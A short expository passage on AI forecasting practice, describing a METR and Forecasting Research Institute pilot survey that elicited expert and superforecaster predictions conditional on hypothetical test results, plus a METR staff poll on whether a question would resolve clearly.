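Forecasters can limit double counting by deciding what each result would mean before they see it. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey that asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate given hypothetical test results. A forecast should also specify what happens if the test changes. In the poll about the end of 2026, METR's staff put the chance that their question would have a clear answer at only about 60%.
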